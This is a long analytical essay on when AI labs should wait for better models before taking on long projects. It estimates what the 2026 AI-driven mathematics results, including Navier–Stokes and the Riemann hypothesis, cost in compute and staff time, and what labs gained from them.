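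At 9%, a one-point gain leads to a little over half a point more, then about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. On these figures, feedback could roughly double the pace of progress and still shrink toward zero without more staff and chips. This is consistent with METR's finding but is hardly independent support, since the paper's lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR. In a July METR note (2026), he and a co-author wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

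Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the economists' figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Naam made his case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Noahpinion in September. He also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report has weakened that argument, but not his point that each improvement in AI research is harder to find than the last.

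Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, treats the question as more open. In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI systems take over research tasks fast enough and the computing they need for those tasks falls fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not a probability because the data are too poor. He is most uncertain about how fast the computing needed for a fixed task is falling, which is g in the waiting rule. His central estimate, pooled from several studies, is a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a lab should not delay any job shorter than 13 months.

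Measuring the pace more precisely would not settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up, and that it can be rapid without being self-amplifying.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones for people. If they are right, agents could speed up research, but only until the easy improvements run out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, is less worried. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models combined great persistence with many easy gains and went from failing at arithmetic to solving a famous problem in about three years.

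Progress could also speed up in some fields and not others. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first in work that software can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. A lab would then have more reason to delay a very long mathematics project than a biology project of the same length. In drug development, W excludes the years of testing because a better model wouldn't shorten them. If choosing a molecule takes two months, W is two months, and the lab should start now.

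### Rivals and the risk of never starting

Suppose a rival starts the two-year job today and can't change models partway through. If models get 10 times as efficient each year, a lab with the same number of chips that waits eight months to start still finishes almost 11 months before the rival. Starting sooner would make the lab finish later, so competition is no reason to hurry.

Rivals matter more when a lab is waiting to save money. Kennedy (2013) notes in a later paper on interstellar travel that only the first arrivals can be sure of a return on their investment. The lab with the $15 million project saves $2.6 million by waiting a month, but it may lose all the credit if another lab publishes first. It may do better to pay for more chips and finish sooner.

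Diverting research compute to open problems also hurts a lab more when it has competitors. A lab with a 60-day lead loses about 3% of it for every two days of delay. The public may lose less, because another lab may still release an equally good model on schedule. The public could therefore be better off if a lab worked on open problems, even if doing so hurt the lab's competitive position.

As models improve, the job gets shorter, and the lab should begin once it would take less than 1/g. Gottbrath and colleagues were relieved to find that the total time spent waiting and working has a minimum, since otherwise it would always be better to wait and nobody would get anything done.

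In the invest-or-apply model, the lab switches from investing to applying only because it has a deadline, which a real lab does not. Suppose instead that the lab faces a constant yearly risk of losing its chance, perhaps because it runs out of money or a government stops it. As long as capability grows faster than that risk reduces the lab's chances, one more day of investment always raises the expected output, so a lab that follows this reasoning will never apply its model to anything. If capability grows tenfold each year, even a 50% yearly risk of losing its chance is not enough to make the lab switch.

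A lab can avoid this by committing in advance to a date, or to a fixed share of its compute for open problems. It should also base its wait on a measured growth rate. Centauri Dreams quotes Kennedy's conclusion that voyagers would be wrong to put off leaving in the hope of a technological breakthrough.

Measured trends can fail too. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on scientific computing that uses the same formula, describes Moore's law as an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Suppose a lab delays a two-year job by eight months because it expects models to improve 10 times a year, but they improve only twofold. Including the delay, the job takes about 23 months, still slightly less than the 24 it would have taken if the lab had started immediately and kept using today's model. If models stop improving, the lab finishes eight months later than if it had started immediately.

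## What the mathematics results of 2026 cost and produced

Between May and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including two that had carried million-dollar prizes since 2000. The companies published enough about the computing to estimate whether such work delays a lab's next model. The smallest campaigns used roughly a few seconds' worth of OpenAI's research compute, and the largest probably used less than a day's worth.

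### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the model at the time, so it would have used some of the computing for testing anyway. Other mathematicians soon built on the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five such papers, one of which disproves another well-known conjecture for the real numbers.

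Anthropic then tried the same problem with Claude Mythos. Its staff gave it to isolated copies of the model, had one copy summarise their ideas, and passed the summary to further copies working independently. Sholto Douglas, an engineer at the company, said Mythos found a "cute, simple proof". The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's, though Mythos reportedly also found OpenAI's solution, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*.

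Douglas took this as a sign of "serious overhang", or unused ability in existing models. If the overhang in mathematics is large, a lab can get many results from the models it already has, without further research on them.

Anthropic knew beforehand that an AI model could solve the problem, as with the later reproduction of one of Astra's results. A better test would be to give an older model a long list of open problems, without hints, and count how many it solves. Still, the reproduction shows that more than one company's model had the ability.

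### Ten problems for $2,000

Around the start of August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of Astra. One gives new limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. Another shows that the closest vector problem, which some proposed encryption methods rely on, is hard to solve even approximately. A third disproves a conjecture by Alain Connes about when two groups (a basic kind of algebraic structure) must be the same.

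OpenAI put the total cost of all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post named after the announcement, read this as the cost per problem, which would make the total as much as $20,000. Either sum is trivial for a frontier lab. OpenAI's staff then used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote a formal proof of each in Lean.

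Willison also noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. Noam Brown confirmed that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, and wrote that it had not solved any Millennium Prize Problem "(yet)" and hadn't spent much on each attempt. If Astra had solved ten of a hundred problems and used the same amount of computing on each, the true cost would be ten times the published one.

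The statistician Nate Silver wondered what human mathematicians could have done with the same resources and strong incentives to work on proofs. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in thezvi, doubts that extra money would have bought much in the short term. Good mathematicians are scarce and already motivated, they take years to train, and those who change fields need time to adjust. Labs have an advantage partly because they can put a model to work on ten unrelated fields in the same week.

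### Claude takes "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's next result came from a failed attempt at a harder problem. The Riemann zeta function is a formula, and the places where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single vertical line. By 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do.

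Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, while he mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude found a way to combine several earlier papers, which raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but it didn't prove the hypothesis.

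Anthropic reported that the two sessions used 31 million output tokens. At Astra's public price of about $50 per million, they would cost about $1,550. The actual cost depends on what the unreleased Claude costs to run and how much input text it processed.

Checking the proof took the time of people with more specialised skills. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied it and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice, and another Anthropic employee worked with Claude on a formal proof in Lean.

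James Maynard of Oxford said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. But he saw no way for this approach to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. Howlett's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* explains that even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would allow rare exceptions, because there are infinitely many zeros.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

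OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the rumours and the new model's jump in performance inspired it to try every Millennium problem still open and a few others.

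The rumours turned out to be about a related problem on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved that problem. OpenAI learned this only after it had finished its own proof, and a dispute over credit followed.

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares the episode to computer security, where a rumour of an unpatched flaw can now be enough for someone to find it with AI agents. He asks whether news of an unpublished proof might similarly set off millions of dollars of spending. This reaction would make sense for a lab if the rumour raised its chance of success. If an attempt costs $15 million, raising the chance from 5% to 50% cuts the expected cost of a solution from $300 million to $30 million.

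OpenAI divided its agents into groups that could communicate internally, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. OpenAI also gave its agents easier problems, including a version of the Euler problem with no outside force on the fluid. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours.

The Euler result surprised OpenAI's researchers and persuaded them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available during the run, they switched the agents to it.

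On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. Astra then wrote it in Lean and verified it, which took another 17 hours.

The agents proved that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in finite time, even though its total energy stays finite. This settles the problem as the Clay Institute posed it, because a proof of such a breakdown counts as a solution under the official statement.

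OpenAI's proof leaves open whether the same thing can happen without an outside force. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. OpenAI has said it does not plan to claim the prize.

The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives told reporters the Navier–Stokes solution had cost "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public price. At the same rate, the 130 billion would cost $6.5 million, which fits what the executives said.

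AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* cites a newsletter headline that put the cost much higher, at more than $40 million, which would mean more than $300 per million output tokens, six times Astra's price. The internal model may well be more expensive to run, and 10,000 agents reading each other's messages also process a lot of input text, which Willison's figure leaves out. But the headline is weak evidence compared with the executives' own statement, even though they had a reason to make the cost sound low.

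### Four thousand problems in October

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from its run on about 4,000 problems. They fall into 372 families of related results. The model was apparently the one that had solved Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI used the same procedure for most of the problems. Computing averaged three hours per result, measured in hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

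Several of the results address questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. One is a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Another improves the known theoretical limit on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices (grids of numbers). That number grows as a power of the matrix's size, and the new method lowers the power from about 2.37 to 2.25. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing in AI models, but nobody has found a case where the new method would be faster in practice.

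The published figures allow only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. Counting each family as one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of what it tried, or 18% if each manuscript counts as one. It may have solved more, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

OpenAI did not say what the run cost, but the Navier–Stokes figures allow a rough guess. In that effort, 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours at a total cost of $6.5 million, or about $7.40 per agent-hour. At that rate, the whole run would have cost about $90,000 if the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, including those it failed to solve. ChatGPT Pro may use several agents' worth of computing at once, but even at ten times the price, the run would have cost about $900,000, a small fraction of what OpenAI spent on one famous problem in September.

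The checking is less complete than for Navier–Stokes. Many of the manuscripts, but not all, come with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Its researchers have withdrawn three, all from a group of manuscripts without Lean proofs, according to thezvi. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that an independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the results. Three withdrawals out of 722 is encouraging, but specialists need months to read this much work.

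### The Riemann hypothesis in November

On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and admitted that he is not yet an expert in some of the mathematics it used.

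He published about 17 million lines of Lean code without an ordinary paper. Volunteers checked the code within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled it without errors. Two independent programs confirmed that its final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, where experts had already vetted the wording. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

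In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that every test passed in his own check at the University of Waterloo, which also covered the broader version of the hypothesis that Alpöge claims to have proved. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and it also passed.

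The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but people don't yet understand it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three companies' models. The guide still depends on thirteen statements it doesn't prove, and readers must rely on the Lean code for those. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

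The Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, published on December 4, 2026, and predicted that rigorous human understanding would be arduous to reach. Its president, Martin Bridson, said of the prize, "We haven't decided", according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Mathematicians are also still reading a rival 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI.

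Alpöge's account describes months of work with Claude and lists mathematical steps from October to November 16, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). The account doesn't give the cost of the computing. Unlike Sumner's day and a half of encouragement, the work also took much of the attention of one of the few people at Anthropic who could have done it.

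Few people had expected the result so soon. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of forecasters with good records had put the chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year at 10%. Such forecasts are a poor guide to how long a lab should wait before trying a hard problem. A lab can learn more by trying the problem cheaply with each new model, as Noam Brown did with the Stanford professor's question.

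### How much research the campaigns displaced

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, or about $1.86 million an hour. The Navier–Stokes solution cost $6.5 million, which is 0.04% of that year's spending, or three and a half hours' worth. All the September problems together cost $15 million, which is 0.09%, or eight hours' worth. Even the doubtful figure of $40 million would be 0.25%, or a little under a day's worth.

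The concern is that mathematics will delay the next model, so a stricter comparison counts only research compute. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget on research, which comes to $930,000 an hour. The table shows how long OpenAI would have taken, at that rate, to spend what each campaign cost. Anthropic paid for Claude's zeta result, but the table uses OpenAI's rate for it too.

| Campaign | Estimated cost at customer prices | Equivalent in OpenAI's 2025 research compute |
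|---|---|---|
| Astra's ten problems | $2,000 to $20,000 | 8 to 77 seconds |
| Claude's zeta bound | about $1,550 | 6 seconds |
| October's 4,000 problems | $90,000 to $900,000 | 6 minutes to 1 hour |
| Navier–Stokes alone | $6.5 million | 7 hours |
| All the September problems | $15 million | 16 hours |

If progress is proportional to spending, the September effort delayed OpenAI's next model by about 16 hours. Under the square-root assumption, the delay was about eight hours. Customer prices include a profit margin, so the chips themselves probably cost less. OpenAI's compute bill has presumably grown since 2025, which would make these delays shorter.

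While it lasted, the September run cost about $170,000 an hour ($15 million over 88 hours), equal to 18% of OpenAI's hourly spending on research compute in 2025. Some researchers may have had to wait for chips that week. Weekly runs of this size would cost $780 million a year, nearly a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 spending on research compute. A lab can easily afford one such run, but a permanent programme would have to compete with the development of its own models.

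These prices also leave out the largest cost, that of making the models. OpenAI could solve ten problems for $2,000 only because it had already spent billions of dollars on research. The timing of the results supports improving the model first, at least for the hardest problems. In early August, Brown reported that Astra had not solved any Millennium problem. A month later, a stronger model solved one. But OpenAI also spent thousands of times more on the second attempt, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the stronger model and how much from the extra spending.

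By contrast, a lab could probably have solved some of the easier problems sooner if it had looked, without spending enough to affect its research. Released models could already reproduce one of Astra's ten results, and Mythos could reproduce the unit-distance result. The overhang therefore justifies a cheap search through many problems with every new model, but it is a much weaker reason for a run like the one on Navier–Stokes.

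### Failures, staff time and laboratories

Companies report successes more fully than failures, which makes problem-solving look cheaper than it is. The September figures are more complete than most, because OpenAI gave the total number of tokens it used across all the problems it tried. Of the 300 billion tokens, 170 billion went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI reported no solution to any other Millennium problem. Including those tokens raises the cost of its one Millennium solution from $6.5 million to $15 million.

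For the ten Astra problems, outsiders don't know how many attempts failed. For the October run, they know the number of problems but not how OpenAI chose them. A list with many obscure questions that few people had tried would produce more solutions than a list of famous ones. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* makes a similar point. It accepts that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics, but finds it hard to tell how common such results are among problems that matter. Epoch therefore uses a fixed collection of open problems, sorted by importance with the advice of mathematicians. Because the list stays the same, unsolved problems count too, Epoch can compare one model with the next, and no company can improve its record by choosing its problems afterwards.

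Nearly all the accounts leave out staff time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the 10,000 agents, but OpenAI hasn't said how many people took part or for how long. If 20 people each spent two weeks on the run, the write-up and the announcement, that would be 40 weeks of work out of about 26,000 a year in a research organisation of 500, or 0.15%, which is close to the share of research compute. The loss would be larger if those 20 people included the ones training the next model.

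Anthropic gave more detail about two cryptography results it published in late July. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Finding each one cost roughly $100,000 in computing at customer prices. Anthropic reported that one researcher worked with Claude over a week on the HAWK attack, and another built the software that let Claude find the AES attack by itself. Even if a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, a week's pay is about $20,000, so the computing was the larger expense, though the researcher is harder to replace.

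People the labs don't pay also do some of the work. Outside volunteers checked the Riemann proof, partly on university computers, and mathematicians will need months or years to understand it. If a lab had to wait for them or pay for all their time, its projects would be slower or more expensive.

Mathematics research is also unusually cheap because it needs no laboratory. Claude's enzyme search took about a quarter as long as the Navier–Stokes run, but Anthropic still has slow laboratory work to do before it knows what the search found. The low cost of the 2026 mathematics results is therefore a poor guide to what a lab would spend on cancer or batteries, where computing may be the smallest expense.

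## What a lab itself gains from solving an outside problem

OpenAI spent about $15 million, at customer prices, on its September mathematics effort, and it doesn't plan to claim the $1 million prize for Navier–Stokes. Any larger return has to come from what the company learns about its models, from publicity, or from customers. If those returns are big enough, work on open problems helps the company improve its models, and the two compete less than one would expect from a shortage of chips.

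### Mathematics as a measure of progress

To improve a model, researchers need to know whether each change has helped. Pachocki said in an interview that OpenAI used mathematics for this because it is much easier to tell whether a model has solved a mathematics problem than whether it has written good software. Mathematics problems can also be arbitrarily hard and still have a definite answer. According to The Transcript Desk, OpenAI's early models failed at simple problems, and later ones solved those but failed at olympiad problems, so the researchers always had an obvious next target.

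His colleague Sébastien Bubeck gives another reason, according to The Decoder. A single mistake ruins a proof. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step proof without an error in about 37% of attempts, but a 1,000-step proof only about once in 23,000. A model that writes long proofs must therefore find and repair its own mistakes, which Bubeck thinks any generally intelligent system has to do. He tracks progress by the length of human thinking a model can imitate, which he estimated had grown in two years from minutes to days or even a week.

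Ordinary tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. If a model solves 49 of 50 problems, a far stronger one can add only one more. Models have reached this point on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest section of Epoch AI's mathematics test. Open problems have no such ceiling, and a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has found. But some problems marked as open already have published answers. OpenAI's models once found answers to ten Erdős problems marked as open, mostly by searching the literature.

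A lab can also use problems that people have solved without publishing the solutions. In the First Proof challenge, mathematicians and computer scientists released problems from their own daily work and allowed a week for answers. OpenAI had a promising model in training, and the researcher James Lee prompted it by hand. One problem came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate. He said the model had produced ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to come up with in a week or two. The organisers thought the AI solutions resembled 19th-century mathematics because they relied heavily on brute-force calculation, but Pachocki said at least one of OpenAI's proofs was shorter than the intended one.

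A lab can measure progress better with a long list of problems than with one famous problem. In October, OpenAI's model solved roughly 9% of about 4,000 problems. If the problems were independent, chance would typically shift that rate by only about half a percentage point, so a rise to 12% with the next model would be clear evidence of improvement. The Navier–Stokes run cost many times more and answered a single yes-or-no question.

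Publishing the solutions makes the list less useful for measuring later models, however, because they may learn the answers from the papers. A lab interested only in measurement would keep its solutions private. When mathematicians advising OpenAI asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, the company refused, saying it needed such tests to develop tools for mathematics and other sciences, Hindustan Times reported. That is a good reason to run the model on open problems, but OpenAI could have run those tests without publishing 722 manuscripts.

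### Does skill in proofs carry over?

Pachocki believes mathematical reasoning definitely transfers to AI research, and notes that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or in other theoretical fields. Bubeck compares the models to students, who learn mathematics because it makes them think logically, even though few will write proofs for a living. He says OpenAI's training methods are general and expects progress in other sciences to follow.

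Both arguments rest on evidence about people. The mathematicians at OpenAI may do well at AI research because the company hires very able people. Similarly, a model that gets better at both proofs and programming may have improved because it is bigger. A proper test would be to give one of two copies of a model extra training in mathematics, then compare them on something unrelated, such as planning laboratory experiments. Without such a test, the claim depends on the judgement of people who work closely with the models but also work for the company that sells them.

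In November, two months after an OpenAI model settled a Millennium problem, the company's agents still failed at three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference. The agents may have used a different model, but success in mathematics had evidently not made such coding routine.

Even if the skill carries over well, that is mainly a reason to train models on mathematics. Running a finished model on a conjecture doesn't change its weights, so it doesn't improve the model. The lab could train a later model on the successful attempts, but it could also use problems with known answers.

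Very long problems may be an exception. Pachocki observes that someone who expects to spend a year on a mathematics problem has no clear way to decide what to do on the first day, even when it is clear what would count as success. A model has to learn to judge partial progress, which he thinks is also the difficulty in fields like medicine and law. Few problems with known answers take a good mathematician a year, so a lab may need open problems to study how well a model judges its progress over that long.

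### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, found new mathematics and also made Gemini cheaper to train. It is a coding agent that improves programs over many rounds. The user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores every later version. In each round, Gemini alters some of the better programs and the evaluator scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection.

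The same loop works for any problem whose solutions a computer can score. In geometry, the score might be how far apart a program places a set of points. In a data centre, it might be how much computing capacity a schedule leaves unused.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists results from the system's first year. AlphaEvolve helped mathematicians, including Terence Tao, solve Erdős problems and improved the known lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be to guarantee that a certain pattern appears. It also found a circuit design that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. In two days it produced better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, which had previously taken people months.

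Garattoni reports Google's launch figures for AlphaEvolve in *Nova IA do Google é capaz de criar e aperfeiçoar algoritmos*. AlphaEvolve saved 0.7% of Google's computing capacity by improving the software that manages its servers, and it sped up the training of new Gemini versions by 1%. A 0.7% saving on OpenAI's 2025 compute bill would have been worth $114 million, more than seven times the cost of its September mathematics effort.

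These figures come from Google, and they don't show that mathematics produced the savings. Engineers could have applied AlphaEvolve to the servers without first giving it a geometry problem. But Google did benefit technically from the mathematical work, although it took a lot of expert time. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding out which scores guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve's developers used what they learned to build an interface for setting up and watching experiments.

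Google now also sells AlphaEvolve. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025, and Google made the system generally available in July 2026. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google gained only 1% in Gemini's training, probably because its engineers had already tuned that training heavily.

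More recently, Google DeepMind has used teams of Gemini 4 agents for similar work. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times*, the agents cut the computing resources that quantum algorithms need, by 290 times in the best case, and checked the new versions in Lean. Google builds its own quantum processors, so better algorithms could eventually help both the company and outside chemists.

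### Publicity, recruits and share listings

OpenAI has used mathematics in its marketing. At a closed preview of Astra for VIP customers in early August, researchers showed the model coordinating several agents to prove a theorem, and Altman suggested it could be the first AI that "invents new things in a way that matters". The researchers also showed it making presentations and reviewing accounts, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Joins Salesforce, Others In Testing Outcome-Based AI Pricing*. The theorem may have impressed the guests, but most companies are more likely to pay for help with presentations and accounts.

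Both labs also wanted to impress investors. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026 at a target valuation of more than $1 trillion, and Friar told employees in August that it aimed to list by 2027. Anthropic listed on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion. In his message that day, Amodei spoke of AI's potential to speed up scientific discovery and medicine, the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

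Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after Anthropic's listing, too late to raise the offer price. If that had been the company's main reason for doing the work, it would have wanted the proof released sooner. Employees and existing investors could still gain if the news raised the share price later, so the timing doesn't rule out a financial motive.

AI labs' sales seem to depend much more on writing code than on proving theorems. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and much of it came from customers using its models to write code, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI disproved the unit-distance conjecture in May, but its revenue grew by 18% that quarter while Anthropic's doubled. One theorem could hardly have changed a quarter's sales, but the comparison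 gives no sign that solving a famous math problem quickly brings in customers.

There is little evidence on recruitment. Ernest Ryu left UCLA and now works at OpenAI, and a mathematician may well want to work where the strongest unreleased models are. But Ryu had solved his problem with ChatGPT, which anyone could use, so his case suggests that releasing a good model can attract researchers too.

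Publicity of this kind also depends on being first. Anthropic got much less attention for reproducing OpenAI's unit-distance result than OpenAI got for announcing it. Labs therefore hurry, as OpenAI did after hearing the rumours in September. If both labs spend millions on the same problem, at least one gets little publicity for its money.

Solving an outside problem can also bring a lab unwelcome attention. Hindustan Times describes the labs' mathematics as "an unusual form of marketing" that started to backfire as Americans grew more sceptical of AI. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed an open letter against the labs' rush to solve problems. Fears that AI could destroy humanity overshadowed the Navier–Stokes announcement within hours.

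### Newport's objection

The day after OpenAI announced the unit-distance result, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport doubted the commercial value of such results in an email to the AI critic Gary Marcus. He wrote that few markets are "smaller and less lucrative than professional academic mathematics". If the new model were brilliant in a general way, he argued, OpenAI would have shown it earning or saving large sums for the kinds of companies it wants as customers. He compared the company to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Marcus published the email with Newport's permission in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*.

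Newport also suspected that the model was very expensive to run. He expected AI-assisted mathematics to rely in the future on smaller, cheaper models inside specially built software. The experiment might therefore have been more about marketing OpenAI's model than advancing the field.

Later results weakened Newport's argument about cost. OpenAI's next ten solutions were cheap, and models already on sale could reproduce one of them. The size of the market also matters less than he suggests, because OpenAI isn't trying to make its money from mathematics departments. A carmaker can gain from winning a race without expecting to sell many racing cars. A mathematician who commented on Marcus's post similarly thought that there was no demand for pure mathematics outside the profession, but that the subject was perfect for advertising because everyone believes it takes enormous intelligence.

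Newport names programming, along with mathematics, as a field that suits these models, and programming has turned out to be extremely lucrative. A company can do very well in a few such fields, even if its models are much less useful elsewhere.

His warning against generalising from mathematics and code to other uses is harder to answer. A proof doesn't show that a model will find a good drug or run a supply chain, and a customer who assumes it does may be disappointed. If the results are advertisements, they show that the model can reason for a long time without a fatal mistake, and buyers should test everything else for themselves.

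### Selling access or owning the discovery

A lab that sells access to its models gets paid whether or not the customer discovers anything, but if it owns all or part of a discovery, it earns more if the discovery succeeds and nothing if it fails.

OpenAI has considered taking a share of the value customers create with its models. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that as AI moved into fields like drug discovery, licensing, agreements over intellectual property and outcome-based pricing would "share in the value created". Efrati reported on the idea in *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers’ AI-Aided Discoveries*, and some readers concluded that OpenAI would claim part of what ordinary users found. Kevin Weil denied this and said Friar meant partnerships that large organisations had shown interest in, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies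 it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that by August OpenAI was letting some major customers pay only when its AI completed a task, such as handling a customer support request. Both sides know quickly whether a support request has gone well, but if OpenAI worked on a drug under the same terms, it could wait ten years to find out whether it would be paid.

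Suppose a drug company offers a lab 2% of the sales of a future medicine in exchange for free use of its models. Testing takes eight years, and the medicine has a 10% chance of reaching the market, which is Inc. Russia's industry benchmark for clinical development. If the medicine succeeds, its sales are $1 billion a year for ten years. The lab's expected income is $20 million, but none of it arrives until testing ends. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the offer is worth about $6 million today, so the lab should prefer any larger fee paid now.

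Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, doubts that drug companies would accept such terms. He writes that AI-designed drugs do better than others in the first safety trials but are no more likely to win approval, because the later trials are the bottleneck. He compares giving a drug company free AI for a share of its sales to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word for a share of his next book. Altman replied that OpenAI wasn't making such deals yet, but that scientific discovery with AI might need so much capital that the company would act as an investor in some projects.

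OpenAI has continued to make deals with drug companies, adding Novo Nordisk in April 2026 to a list that already included Moderna and Sanofi. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* mentioned Friar's earlier idea of taking a portion of drug sales, but neither company responded to the outlet's request for comment. In October, OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a startup that builds agents to help drug companies manage development (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*). The purchase takes OpenAI closer to the slow stages that Albergotti describes.

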